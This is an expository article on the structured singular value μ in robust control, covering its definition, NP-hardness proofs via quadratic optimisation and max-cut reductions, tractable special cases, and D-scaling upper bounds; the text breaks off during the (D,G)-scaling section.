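# Why the structured singular value is NP-hard to compute, and what the bounds used in its place guarantee

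## What does the structured singular value measure?

The structured singular value, written μ, measures how far a machine can differ from its mathematical model before the feedback that steers the machine becomes unstable. The larger μ is, the smaller the model error that can make the feedback unstable. John Doyle gave the quantity its name and Greek letter in 1982, and it became a central tool of robust control, the branch of control engineering that treats every model as only approximately right.

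Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Engineers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on μ and base their decisions on those. Researchers trying to prove that a neural network never gives a forbidden output face a similar obstacle and also use bounds.

### Feedback and the errors in a model

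In a feedback loop, measurements of a system determine how it is adjusted. A cruise control, for example, compares a car's speed with the speed the driver chose and adjusts the throttle. Engineers call the system being controlled the plant and the device that computes the commands the controller. If corrections are too strong or too late, each one can overshoot and require a larger one in response, so the oscillation grows and the loop is unstable. In a stable loop, disturbances die out.

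Engineers check stability on a model of the plant, and the model is never exact. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, trace robust control to a run of embarrassments around 1975. LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control, the prestigious design method of the time, produced controllers that were optimal for the model. In one classified study, an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. The designers had not checked how much model error the control loop could tolerate. In 1978, Doyle showed with a simple counterexample that an LQG controller could become unstable with almost no model error.

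Engineers had long known how to measure this tolerance, which they called the stability margin, for a single loop. Systems with several loops were harder. Engineers usually varied the gain of one loop while holding the others at their nominal values, but a design can pass that test in every loop and still become unstable when two gains drift slightly at the same time. A useful margin therefore has to cover all the errors at once.

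### Pulling the uncertainty out

Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, illustrate the next step with a mass on a spring with a damper. The mass m, damping c and stiffness k are all uncertain. They write the stiffness as k = k̄(1 + w δ), where k̄ is the nominal value, w is the relative size of the possible error (0.1 for ten percent) and δ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. They write the mass and damping the same way, each with its own w and δ.

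The spring force on a displacement x is then k̄x + w δ k̄x. The first term contains nothing unknown, and the second is the known signal k̄x multiplied by δ and then by w. The mass works similarly, although the equation of motion divides by it. Under a force F, the acceleration a satisfies a = F/m̄ − w δ a, so δ again multiplies a signal and the product goes back into the equations. Each unknown therefore acts as a box with one input and one output, and an engineer can redraw the diagram with all the boxes on one side and everything known on the other.

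The known part is called M. The boxes go along the diagonal of a matrix Δ, here Δ = diag(δm, δc, δk), with zeros everywhere else, and the two matrices feed each other in a loop:

u = Mv,  v = Δu.

Safonov set up the problem in this form in his 1977 doctoral thesis. Each independent unknown in Δ is an uncertainty block, and Fu's *Two Challenging Problems in Control Theory* lists the kinds. A real number represents a physical parameter such as a mass, a friction coefficient or a resistance. A complex number represents an error in both the strength and the timing of a signal. A full complex matrix represents dynamics that the modeller left out, where any input may affect any output. If one unknown appears in several places in the equations, its block repeats the same number along the diagonal. The problem is called real μ when all the blocks are real, complex μ when all are complex, and mixed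 μ when both kinds occur.

The zeros in Δ show which signals each error does not act on. The error in the stiffness, for example, acts only on the spring's signal. Packard and Doyle point out that such structure appears even if the engineer knows nothing about the error inside each component. When three components are connected, each with its own arbitrary error, Δ for the whole system has three separate blocks.

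M also depends on frequency, because physical systems respond differently to slow and fast signals. A linear system turns a sine wave into a sine wave of the same frequency with a different amplitude and a shifted phase, and one complex number records both changes. At each frequency ω, M is therefore a matrix of complex numbers, M(jω), where j is the square root of −1. These matrices are enough to determine whether the loop is stable. Suppose that the loop is stable when Δ = 0 and that the uncertainty then grows gradually. Before the loop becomes unstable, it must pass through a borderline state in which an oscillation at some frequency sustains itself with no outside input. In that state the two loop equations give u = MΔu for some nonzero u, so the matrix I − MΔ is singular, meaning its determinant is zero.

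### The definition

The structured singular value looks for the smallest uncertainty that produces this borderline state:

μ(M) = 1 / min { ‖Δ‖ : Δ has the allowed structure and det(I − MΔ) = 0 }.

Here ‖Δ‖ is the norm of Δ, its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which Δ can lengthen a vector. For a diagonal Δ it is the largest |δ| on the diagonal, so the size of a combination of errors is the size of the largest one. If the smallest allowed Δ that makes the matrix singular has size 0.5, μ is 2, and if it has size 4, μ is 0.25. If no allowed Δ makes the matrix singular, μ is 0 by convention.

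For some matrices M, no allowed Δ makes I − MΔ singular. Suppose M has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and Δ is diagonal with two independent scalar uncertainties, δ1 and δ2. Then I − MΔ has rows (1, −δ2) and (0, 1), so its determinant is always 1. A signal can pass from the second channel to the first but not back, so no error in either channel can close a loop.

The value of μ that matters most in practice is 1, because engineers choose the weights w so that the errors they consider possible range up to size 1. If μ(M(jω)) is below 1 at every frequency, no error in that range destabilises the loop. If μ reaches 1 at some frequency, at least one of them does. This assumes that M itself is stable, meaning that the loop is stable when the model is right. In general, the loop is sure to remain stable only for errors smaller than one divided by the peak of μ over all frequencies.

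Packard and Doyle call defining μ as the reciprocal of the margin, rather than the margin itself, partly a matter of taste, but they also give reasons for it. Complex μ varies continuously with M, doubles when M doubles, and generalises two familiar quantities. If Δ may be any complex matrix, μ is the norm of M. If Δ must be a single complex number times the identity, μ is the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. *Rigidity of the structured singular value and applications* (Pal and Tomar, 2026) uses the same definition with any linear subspace of matrices as the allowed structure.

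The structured singular value μ resembles a norm but is not one. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) has μ = 0, and so does the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), but their sum has μ = 1 because the two one-way channels together form a loop.

*Bounded Real Lemma and Structured Singular Value Versus Diagonal Scaling* (Ball, Groenewald and ter Horst, 2014) credits Safonov and Doyle with introducing the concept independently. Safonov defined the margin for diagonal uncertainties in a 1980 technical report and called it km; Doyle's μ is its reciprocal. Safonov's journal article, *Stability margins of diagonally perturbed multivariable feedback systems*, and Doyle's both appeared in the same journal in 1982.

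### The small gain theorem and its pessimism

Before μ, the standard tool was the small gain theorem. In matrix form, it guarantees that I − MΔ is not singular if ‖M‖·‖Δ‖ < 1. A signal is multiplied by at most ‖M‖·‖Δ‖ on each trip round the loop, so it fades if that factor is below 1. Every uncertainty Δ with norm below 1/‖M‖ is therefore harmless. Treil, in *The Gap Between Complex Structured Singular Value µ and Its Upper Bound*, attributes the theorem to George Zames, who proved it in the 1960s for a much wider class of systems.

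If Δ may be any matrix, the smallest Δ that makes I − MΔ singular has size 1/‖M‖. Packard and Doyle construct one. Let v be a unit vector that M lengthens most, so that Mv = ‖M‖u for some unit vector u, and let Δ be the matrix that sends u to v/‖M‖ and everything perpendicular to u to zero. Then Δ has size 1/‖M‖, and MΔu = u, so I − MΔ is singular.

The trouble is that this Δ usually does not have the allowed structure. An example small enough to do by hand makes the point. Let M have rows (0, 100) and (0.01, 0), and let Δ = diag(δ1, δ2). Then

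MΔ has rows (0, 100δ2) and (0.01δ1, 0),

and therefore

det(I − MΔ) = 1 − (100δ2)(0.01δ1) = 1 − δ1δ2.

The determinant is zero only if δ1δ2 = 1, which requires at least one of the two to have absolute value 1 or more. The values δ1 = δ2 = 1 satisfy the equation, so the smallest destabilizing uncertainty has size 1 and μ = 1. The norm of M is 100, so an engineer who relied on the small gain theorem would conclude that the loop is safe only against errors below 0.01, a hundredth of what it can tolerate.

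The factor of 100 comes from a signal path between the two uncertainties. The destabilizing unstructured Δ constructed above has a single nonzero entry, 0.01, in the second row and first column. This entry carries the signal from the input of the first box to the output of the second. Independent uncertainties have no such path, so the off-diagonal entries of the structured Δ are zero.

The norm can exceed μ by an arbitrarily large factor. Treil gives the example of the matrix with rows (1, R) and (0, 1). With two scalar uncertainties the determinant is (1 − δ1)(1 − δ2), so μ = 1 for every R, while the norm is roughly R when R is large. Matrices of this shape come from plants in which one channel strongly affects another but is not affected by it. A NASA workshop lecture describes such a plant, with two integrators, in which the second input reaches the first output at ten times its normal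 strength and the first input does not affect the second output. The controller feeds each output back to its own input with a minus sign.

Suppose the strength of each input command may be off by a factor 1 + δ. M is then triangular, with −1/(1 + jω) in both diagonal entries and the cross-feed only off the diagonal. The determinant is (1 + δ1/(1 + jω))(1 + δ2/(1 + jω)), which does not depend on the cross-feed. So μ = 1/√(1 + ω²), which peaks at 1 at frequency zero. The corresponding destabilizing error is δ = −1, which cuts off a channel and leaves its integrator with no feedback. The norm of M peaks at about 5.1 near ω = 1, so it guarantees stability only for gain errors up to about 20 percent, whereas μ guarantees it for any error below 100 percent.

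### Performance as one more block

A stable system can still perform badly, like an aircraft that returns to its course after every gust but only after a detour of several miles. Performance requirements typically limit the gain from a disturbance d to an error e, with units chosen so that the limit is 1. Robust performance means that the requirement holds for every allowed uncertainty, not only for the nominal model.

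The gain from d to e is a norm, and a matrix's norm equals its μ when the uncertainty is one full block. So the gain is below 1 exactly when connecting e back to d through any matrix of size up to 1 leaves the loop nonsingular. This matrix, ΔP, is a fictitious uncertainty, which the analyst adds to Δ as one more block before computing μ for the enlarged structure. Safonov and Fan credit this method to Doyle, Wall and Stein's *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty* (1982).

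Packard and Doyle prove that this works by factoring a determinant. Split M into parts, with M22 the part that the real uncertainty Δ is connected to, and write S(Δ) for the matrix from d to e once Δ is in place. Then

det(I − M·diag(ΔP, Δ)) = det(I − M22Δ) · det(I − S(Δ)ΔP).

The left side is nonzero for all blocks up to size 1 exactly when μ of the enlarged problem is below 1. The first factor on the right is nonzero when the loop is stable, and the second when the gain from d to e is below 1. So μ below 1 guarantees both stability and a gain below 1. If μ is, for instance, just below 1.25, the guarantee is only that the gain stays below 1.25 for uncertainties up to size 0.8.

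Performance questions therefore always involve structured uncertainty. Even when a plant's actual uncertainty is a single full block, for which the small gain theorem is exact, adding ΔP makes two blocks.

### What NP-hard means

Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the input. They work with yes-or-no questions and take the numbers in the input to be rational so that its length is well defined. For μ, the question is whether μ(M) is at least β, given M, a block structure and a number β. This is equivalent to asking whether some allowed Δ of size at most 1/β makes I − MΔ singular. Restricting the problem to a yes-or-no question loses little because, as Fu explains, anyone who can answer it quickly can find μ(M) by bisection. Each answer halves the interval containing μ(M), so twenty answers shrink it about a millionfold.

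The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Checking whether one given matrix is singular is in P. If the number of steps grows like n³, doubling n multiplies the work by eight, which is manageable. If it grows like 2ⁿ, each added unknown doubles the work, and a problem with fifty unknowns is already impractical or nearly so.

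NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof may be to find. Fu's example is the problem of deciding whether a bowl-shaped (convex) quadratic function of n variables, each between −1 and 1, exceeds a given value α anywhere in this box. The function's maximum lies at a corner, so if the answer is "yes", some corner proves it, and checking that corner means evaluating the function once. But the box has 2ⁿ corners, more than 10¹⁵ when n is 50. The minimum of the same function can be found in polynomial time.

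A polynomial reduction from problem A to problem B is an algorithm that turns any instance of A, in polynomial time, into an instance of B with the same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for B therefore gives one for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The yes-or-no form of the travelling salesman problem is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Computer scientists generally believe that P and NP differ.

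NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so the matrices engineers meet may be much easier to handle than those in a hardness proof. It also concerns exact answers, and whether a fast method can closely approximate the value is a separate question with its own proofs.

### What the two bounds prove

Exact computation is generally intractable, so engineers have to compute both a lower and an upper bound, according to the documentation of the μ software from ONERA, the French aerospace research agency. These bounds serve different purposes.

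An upper bound is a number that μ cannot exceed. If the upper bound is 0.9 at every frequency, then no allowed uncertainty smaller than 1/0.9, about 1.11, can destabilise the loop. This proof covers infinitely many uncertainties without examining each one. The norm is the crudest upper bound. It comes from allowing every matrix as Δ, not just those in the true set, so it is at least as large as μ. Replacing a hard problem with an easier one that allows more possibilities is called a relaxation.

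A lower bound on μ shows that a harmful perturbation exists by giving an example. If a Δ of the allowed structure has size 1.25 and makes I − MΔ singular, then μ is at least 1/1.25 = 0.8, and anyone can check this by computing one determinant.

The upper bound of 0.9 guarantees that the loop survives every error smaller than 1.11, and the lower bound of 0.8 comes with a specific error of size 1.25 that makes it fail. The bounds don't show whether an error of a size in between could also make it fail. If the engineer only needs to know whether μ is below 1, the upper bound is enough. Bounds of 0.8 and 1.3 would not settle that question, because they would neither prove that the loop survives every error up to size 1 nor provide an error of size 1 or less that makes it fail.

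Some papers bound the margin instead of μ. Because the margin is the reciprocal of μ, a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other. The "readily computable lower bound" in the abstract of Safonov's 1982 article is a lower bound on the margin, so it gives an upper bound on μ and a proof of safety.

For complex blocks, it follows directly from the definition that μ is at least the spectral radius of M and at most its norm. In the example with 100 and 0.01, these bounds are 1 and 100. Packard and Doyle note that the two can be arbitrarily far apart. Better methods tighten them by changing M in ways that don't change μ. For the upper bound, this means changing the units of the signals in the loop, which lowers the bound from 100 to 1 in this example.

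## Why is computing it exactly NP-hard?

Rescaling the signals settles the two-by-two example with 100 and 0.01, but no fast method can settle every μ problem unless P = NP. Braatz, Young, Doyle and a colleague proved this for real and mixed μ in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (1994). They rewrote an optimisation problem already known to be NP-hard as a robustness question about a feedback loop.

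### A quadratic function on a box

Let x1, …, xn be real variables, each with an interval of its own, so that the point x = (x1, …, xn) lies in a box. Let

f(x) = xᵀAx + pᵀx + c,

where A is a matrix, p a vector and c a number. The term xᵀAx is shorthand for the sum of all the products Aij·xi·xj. The problem is to find the largest value of |f(x)| in the box or, as a yes-or-no question, to decide whether |f(x)| is at least k somewhere in it.

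The matrix A may be indefinite, so f can curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. A search that always moves uphill can then end at a corner where f is higher than at neighbouring corners but not the highest in the box. Murty and Kabadi proved in 1987 that the yes-or-no problem is NP-hard. Vavasis proved in 1990 that it is in NP, so it is NP-complete. Braatz and colleagues credit Murty and Kabadi with the first use of combinatorial complexity theory on a continuous optimisation problem.

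The maximum cut problem shows where the difficulty comes from. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. The task is to divide the vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups, and it is NP-hard. To write it as a quadratic problem, give each vertex i a variable xi between −1 and 1, where 1 stands for one group and −1 for the other. An edge between i and j contributes (1 − xi·xj)/2, which is 1 if its ends are in different groups and 0 if they are in the same group. Let f(x) be the sum of these contributions over all edges.

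The function f is linear in each variable when the others are fixed, so it reaches its maximum at one end of that variable's interval. Some corner of the box therefore attains the maximum, which is the size of the largest cut. Since f is never negative in this box, the absolute value makes no difference. For a triangle the maximum is 2, because any division of three vertices into two groups puts at least two of them in the same group. No known algorithm finds the largest cut of every graph in polynomial time.

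### From the quadratic to a feedback loop

Braatz and colleagues treat the box as the uncertainty and f as the performance requirement. Let x̄ be the centre of the box and w the vector of its half-widths. Every point of the box then has the form x̄ + Dw, where D is a diagonal matrix whose entries δ1, …, δn are real errors between −1 and 1. The value f(x) becomes the gain from a disturbance to an output, and the yes-or-no question becomes whether the worst-case gain reaches k. Adding a performance block turns this into a question about whether a matrix can be singular.

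Each δi has to appear twice in Δ, because f contains products of two variables. The structure is

Δ = diag(δ1, …, δn, δ1, …, δn, δc),

where the δi are real and δc, the performance block, is a single complex number. The matrix M has three rows of blocks:

(0, 0, kw)

(kA, 0, kAx̄)

(x̄ᵀA + pᵀ, wᵀ, f(x̄)).

To see what M does, follow a signal d that enters through the last column. The first row multiplies it by kw, and the first set of δ's turns the result into kDw·d. The second row adds x̄d to this and multiplies by kA, which gives kA(x̄ + kDw)d, and the second set of δ's multiplies that by D. The last row adds up the pieces, and the total is f(x̄ + kDw)·d. This signal passes through δc and returns to where it started. The loop sustains itself if one trip multiplies the signal by exactly 1, and indeed

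det(I − MΔ) = 1 − δc·f(x̄ + kDw).

By definition, μ(M) ≥ k exactly when some allowed Δ of size at most 1/k makes this determinant zero. As each δi ranges from −1/k to 1/k, kδi ranges from −1 to 1, so the point x = x̄ + kDw ranges over exactly the box. The determinant is zero exactly when δc = 1/f(x), which has size at most 1/k exactly when |f(x)| ≥ k. So μ(M) ≥ k exactly when |f(x)| ≥ k somewhere in the box.

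For a polynomial reduction, M must also be easy to write down. For a quadratic problem with n variables, M has 2n + 1 rows and columns. Braatz and colleagues note that the μ problem has fewer than four times as many parameters as the quadratic problem.

The matrix M depends on k, and k is also the threshold for μ(M), so μ(M) is not in general the maximum of |f|. Finding the maximum requires comparing μ(M) with k for a series of values of k, chosen for example by bisection.

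### The smallest case by hand

Let f(x) = x1·x2, with both variables between −1 and 1. The centre is zero and the half-widths are 1. The matrix A has zeros on the diagonal and 1/2 in the other two places, so M is 5 by 5. The determinant is

det(I − MΔ) = 1 − k²·δc·δ1·δ2.

The determinant is zero when the product of the three unknowns is 1/k². Their maximum is smallest when all three equal k^(−2/3), so μ(M) = k^(2/3).

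For k = 1/8, μ is 1/4, which is above k, so |x1·x2| can reach 1/8. For k = 8, μ is 4, which is below k, so |x1·x2| cannot reach 8. In general μ is k^(2/3), which is at least k only for k up to 1, so the μ test correctly gives 1 as the maximum of |x1·x2|.

If f is a single product, all the unknowns can be chosen to increase it. With 50 variables, f can contain 1,275 different squares and products, and changing the sign of one δi to increase some of them decreases others. Finding the best compromise among these terms is hard, and the feedback loop problem has the same difficulty.

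Braatz and colleagues point out that the correspondence also lets μ software bound the answers to some optimisation problems unrelated to control. If a computed upper bound on μ(M) is below k, then |f| is below k everywhere in the box. If a lower bound comes with a Δ of size at most 1/k, that Δ gives a point where |f| is at least k. The method also extends from boxes to general linear constraints, but the resulting μ problems are impractically large.

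### Complex blocks do not make it easier

Engineers had some reason to hope that mixed problems would be easier than purely real ones, because complex uncertainties had seemed to behave better in numerical work. Complex uncertainties are hard to avoid, since a model of a real system always omits some dynamics. If mixed problems had been easy, the hardness of real μ would therefore have mattered little in practice.

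The 1994 construction covers this case too, because δc is already complex. When the δi are real, f(x) is real, so the value of δc that makes the determinant zero is the real number 1/f(x). Real μ and mixed μ are therefore equal for this M.

A trivial way to make a hard mixed problem is to take a hard real one and attach a complex block that affects nothing. Braatz and colleagues exclude such cases by restricting their theorem to problems in which μ for all the blocks together exceeds μ for the real blocks alone. Their construction meets this condition. With δc = 0 the determinant is 1 whatever the real unknowns are, so μ for the real blocks alone is zero, and the determinant can vanish only when δc is nonzero.

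Using a 1993 paper by Packard and Pandey on continuity, Braatz and colleagues also conclude that the problem remains NP-hard when restricted to cases where μ is a continuous function of M. The hardness therefore does not depend on the jumps that real μ can make when M changes slightly.

### The proofs that go through graphs

Others had already proved that computing real μ is NP-hard, starting from questions about matrices rather than feedback loops. Fu credits Poljak and Rohn with the first proof, although their article appeared in 1993, a year after a similar one by Demmel. Poljak and Rohn asked whether a matrix whose entries are each known only to within an interval could be singular. Demmel studied how much the entries of a matrix must change before it becomes singular.

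Testing whether an interval matrix contains a singular matrix is a real μ problem, with one real uncertainty for each entry. *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) reports that Poljak and Rohn only hinted at the consequence that computing μ is NP-hard, and that Braatz and colleagues drew it explicitly.

Foniok (2007), in *P-matrix recognition is co-NP-complete*, writes out the reduction step by step. Take a graph with n vertices and m edges, and let G be its adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever an edge joins two vertices and zeros elsewhere. Let A = ℓI − G, with ℓ = 2m + 1. Now let r(A) be the largest value of zᵀAy when every entry of y and z is 1 or −1. The diagonal of A is so large that choosing z = y is always best. The vector y then divides the vertices into two groups, and

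yᵀAy = nℓ − 2m + 4 × (number of edges cut).

So whoever knows r(A) knows the size of the largest cut.

The remaining step connects r(A) with singularity. Suppose every entry of A⁻¹ may be wrong by up to ε. The smallest ε for which some matrix in this range is singular is 1/r(A). To see that this ε is enough, take a maximizing y, so that yᵀAy = r(A), and subtract yyᵀ/r(A) from A⁻¹. This changes each entry by exactly 1/r(A), and the new matrix is singular because it sends the nonzero vector Ay to y − y(yᵀAy)/r(A) = 0.

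No smaller ε works. Suppose that A⁻¹ + E is singular and every entry of E is at most ε in absolute value. Let x be a nonzero vector with (A⁻¹ + E)x = 0, scaled so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1. Then every entry of Ex is at most ε in absolute value. Let z be the vector of signs of x. Since x = −AEx, we have 1 = zᵀx = zᵀA(−Ex) ≤ ε·r(A). So ε is at least 1/r(A), and the μ of this problem is r(A).

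For the triangle, n = 3, m = 3 and ℓ = 7, and the largest cut has 2 edges, so r(A) = 21 − 6 + 8 = 23. The matrix A⁻¹ has 0.15 on the diagonal and 0.025 elsewhere. If each of its nine entries may be off by up to 1/23, or about 0.043, some combination of errors makes it singular. No combination does if the tolerance is any smaller. If the largest cut had one edge, μ would be 19 instead of 23. In this construction, unlike the 1994 one, μ gives the answer directly.

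The strength of a hardness result depends on the problem the proof starts from. Around the same time, Nemirovskii proved that several related questions about interval matrices are hard, including whether every matrix in the range is stable. His proof starts from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. As Blondel and Tsitsiklis explain, that problem is hard only when the numbers have very many digits, so his proof left open the possibility that the matrix questions are easy when the entries are short. Poljak and Rohn's proof starts from maximum cut and uses matrices with small entries, so it shows that their problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays NP-hard even when the numbers are small.

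The 1994 construction can give an equally strong result. If f counts cut edges, its matrix A contains only zeros and −1/4, and its constant c is half the number of edges, so the M built from it also has small entries.

Coxson and DeMarco found another proof that, according to Fu, also starts from a quadratic function on a box. Their 1994 article proves that approximating real μ arbitrarily closely is also hard.

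### When every unknown is complex

All of these proofs need some real unknowns. In the 1994 construction, the determinant formula remains true when the δi are complex, but x can then leave the real box, which can change the maximum. For example, the largest value of |x1² − x2²| is 1 when both variables are real and between −1 and 1. If they may be any complex numbers of size up to 1, then x1 = 1 and x2 = j give 2. Purely complex μ therefore corresponds to a different maximisation problem, which Murty and Kabadi's theorem does not cover and which could have been easier.

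Toker and Özbay (1998) proved in *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation and related problems* that deciding whether μ(M) is below 1 is NP-hard when every uncertainty is complex. According to Blondel and Tsitsiklis, the proof extends the quadratic approach: they first showed that a suitable quadratic problem in complex variables is NP-hard, then reduced it to complex μ.

They also proved hardness for two tasks closer to engineering practice: deciding whether μ stays below 1 at every frequency, and synthesis, which means finding a controller that brings the peak of μ below 1. With their result, exact computation is known to be NP-hard for real, mixed and complex problems.

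### A gap in what follows for related problems

Numerical analysts often study how far a matrix is from the nearest singular one, and computing μ looks like a problem of this kind. If M is invertible, I − MΔ is singular exactly when M⁻¹ − Δ is, so 1/μ is the distance from M⁻¹ to the nearest singular matrix reachable by a change Δ of the allowed structure. One might conclude that such structured distance problems are NP-hard because μ is.

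Noferini and Poloni (2026), in *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited*, warn that this does not follow immediately, because the M in the quadratic reduction is singular and so has no inverse. Its first row of blocks, (0, 0, kw), consists of n rows of numbers that are all multiples of one another, so M is singular whenever there are at least two variables.

The caveat does not affect the hardness of μ, because the definition of μ never uses an inverse. It concerns distances measured by the norm ‖Δ‖. Poljak and Rohn's theorem is also about a structured distance, but it measures the size of a change by its largest entry. Noferini and Poloni also cite a 2023 result by Zhang, Xia and Zhan, who proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a given affine family of real matrices (a fixed matrix plus any combination of certain others) contains a singular matrix. If it contains none, there is no distance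 to compute in any norm, so the distance problem is still hard for arbitrary real structures. The quadratic reduction does not establish hardness for the special case of block-diagonal changes and an invertible M.

### Which problems stay easy

An NP-hardness theorem covers a whole class of problems, and parts of that class can be easy. The clearest example is a matrix M of rank one, which has the form abᵀ for two vectors a and b. If the blocks are separate scalars, then

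det(I − MΔ) = 1 − (a1b1δ1 + a2b2δ2 + … + anbnδn).

When M has rank one, the unknowns no longer multiply one another. If they are all complex, each can have the phase that makes its term positive, so μ is |a1b1| + … + |anbn|. If the unknowns are real and the coefficients complex, the real part of the sum must equal 1 and the imaginary part 0. Finding the smallest δ's that satisfy these two linear equations is a small linear program. Braatz and colleagues cite 1991 work by Chen, Fan and Nett for the result that, for rank-one M, the computation grows more slowly than the size of the problem, whatever the block structure.

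Rank-one problems arise in control when the uncertain parameters enter linearly into the loop's characteristic polynomial, whose roots determine whether the loop is stable. Blondel and Tsitsiklis report that an algorithm by Sideris can check stability in that case with a number of operations proportional to m³n², where m is the number of parameters and n is the degree of the polynomial. If each coefficient varies independently in its own interval, the check is even easier, since Kharitonov's theorem, published in 1978, reduces it to testing four particular polynomials.

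The problem becomes hard as soon as parameters multiply each other. Blondel and Tsitsiklis prove this with a polynomial of degree one. They start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true-or-false variables satisfies at least K of a list of logical conditions, each involving at most two variables. Each variable becomes a parameter between 0 and 1, and the condition "u or v", for example, becomes u + v − uv, which is 1 if either is true and 0 if both are false. Let S be the sum of these expressions. The polynomial s + K − S has a single root, s = S − K, which is negative for all parameter values exactly when no assignment satisfies at least K conditions. A method that quickly decides whether the polynomial is stable for all parameter values would therefore also solve the logical problem quickly.

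μ is also easy to compute when M is Hermitian, meaning that it equals its own conjugate transpose. Its norm is then |λ| for some real eigenvalue λ. The uncertainty Δ = I/λ fits every block structure and makes I − MΔ singular, so μ equals the norm.

Exact computation is also feasible when there are few unknowns, which is the most important exception in practice. If M is real and each unknown is a real number appearing once, the determinant changes linearly with each unknown while the others are held fixed. Foniok gives the proof that such a function is nonzero throughout a box exactly when it has the same sign at every corner. With ten unknowns, testing whether the loop tolerates all errors up to a given size therefore takes 1,024 determinants, one for each corner.

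For other structures, checking the corners is not enough, but the question can still be written as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. Blondel and Tsitsiklis cite an algorithm by Basu, Pollack and Roy that solves such systems in a number of steps that is exponential only in the number of variables. For a model with four uncertain scalars, for example, the time to decide the μ question exactly grows only as a fixed power of the size of M, though the power may be too high for practical use. The worst cases take so long because they have many independent unknowns, so a large plant with few unknowns can be much easier to analyze exactly than a small plant with many.

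### What the authors expected

Braatz and colleagues wrote that their results strongly suggest that "it is futile to pursue exact methods" for general systems with real or mixed uncertainty, except small ones. They also warned against reading too much into this, because practical algorithms exist for other NP-hard problems, usually based on approximation, rules of thumb, local search or branch and bound. They expected a combination of these methods, adapted to the structure of μ, to approximate it in polynomial time for typical problems.

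Their evidence for this was numerical work that two of them did with Matthew Newlin. In *µ analysis with real parametric uncertainty* (1991), Young, Newlin and Doyle expected to develop practical algorithms for medium-size problems, meaning those with fewer than 100 parameters. They considered problems of this size large enough to be of engineering interest.

The weak point of this forecast is the word "typical", which nobody had defined. Blondel and Tsitsiklis describe the same problem in complexity theory generally, where it is often hard to give "on average" a precise and reasonable meaning. The hardness theorems don't show how often an aircraft or a chemical plant produces a hard matrix, and only experience with real models can.

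Many researchers had been looking for algorithms that compute μ exactly. According to Blondel and Tsitsiklis, the hardness results were part of the reason research shifted to approximations that are easy to compute and as close as possible to the true value.

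## How does scaling produce an upper bound, and when is it exact?

D-scaling, the most widely used upper bound, minimizes the norm of M by changing the units of its signals, for example from volts to millivolts.

### Rescaling the loop

Let D be an invertible matrix that commutes with every allowed Δ, so that DΔ = ΔD. In terms of the rescaled signals Du and Dv, the loop equations u = Mv and v = Δu become

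Du = (DMD⁻¹)Dv,  Dv = Δ(Du).

The uncertainty is the same as before, and DMD⁻¹ has taken the place of M. The determinant confirms it:

det(I − DMD⁻¹Δ) = det(D(I − MΔ)D⁻¹) = det(I − MΔ).

The same uncertainties make both matrices singular, so μ(DMD⁻¹) = μ(M). A matrix's norm is never below its μ, and therefore

μ(M) ≤ ‖DMD⁻¹‖ for every such D.

The D-scaling bound is the smallest value that the right side can reach or approach.

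The block structure determines which D are allowed. If the blocks are separate scalars, D can be any diagonal matrix with nonzero entries. A full block mixes all its signals, so they must share one scaling factor. A repeated scalar block δI commutes with every matrix, so D can have any invertible matrix there. Packard and Doyle note that positive definite scalings are enough, and that one of the factors can be set to 1 because only their ratios matter.

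For the matrix with rows (0, 100) and (0.01, 0) and D = diag(d1, d2),

DMD⁻¹ has rows (0, 100·d1/d2) and (0.01·d2/d1, 0).

With d1/d2 = 0.01, both nonzero entries are 1, so the norm equals μ. For Treil's matrix, with rows (1, R) and (0, 1), scaling multiplies R by d1/d2. The norm approaches 1 as that ratio shrinks but never reaches it, because reaching it would require a singular D. In the NASA example, the same scaling makes the one-way cross-feed arbitrarily small.

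### Why the best scaling is easy to find

All this would be of little use if finding the best D were as hard as finding the worst Δ. Take D positive definite and let X = D². The condition ‖DMD⁻¹‖ < β means that |DMv| < β|Dv| for every nonzero vector v. Squaring both sides, with α = β², turns this into the condition that

M*XM − αX is negative definite,

where M* is the conjugate transpose of M. In other words, v*(M*XM − αX)v is negative for every nonzero v. This is a linear matrix inequality: the unknown X appears only to the first power. If two matrices satisfy it, so does every weighted average of them, so the solutions form a convex set.

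In the example, with X = diag(x1, x2),

M*XM − αX = diag(0.0001·x2 − αx1, 10000·x1 − αx2).

Both entries are negative exactly when x2/x1 lies between 10,000/α and 10,000α. Such a ratio exists if and only if α is above 1, so the bound is 1.

Linearity is also why the bound can be computed in polynomial time. If a trial X fails, an eigenvalue computation finds a vector v for which v*(M*XM − αX)v ≥ 0. With v fixed, this expression is linear in X, so it defines a plane through the space of candidates, with every solution on one side. The ellipsoid method keeps an ellipsoid that must contain any solutions, tests its centre, and uses the plane to move to a smaller ellipsoid. The volume shrinks at a predictable rate, so the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of unknowns and the number of digits wanted. Bisection on α then finds the bound to any accuracy. Practical software uses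 faster methods for the same convex problem.

Nothing similar works for Δ itself, because the average of two destabilizing uncertainties is usually not destabilizing.

### What changes when an unknown is real

D-scaling ignores whether a scalar block is real or complex, so its bound can be loose when a block is real. For example, if M is the single number j and δ is real, then 1 − jδ is never zero, so μ = 0. Rescaling a single number doesn't change it, so the D-scaling bound is |j| = 1.

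The (D,G)-scaling bound adds a second unknown matrix, G. It is Hermitian, has blocks only in the positions of the real unknowns, and is zero elsewhere. The condition becomes

M*XM + j(GM − M*G) − αX is negative definite.

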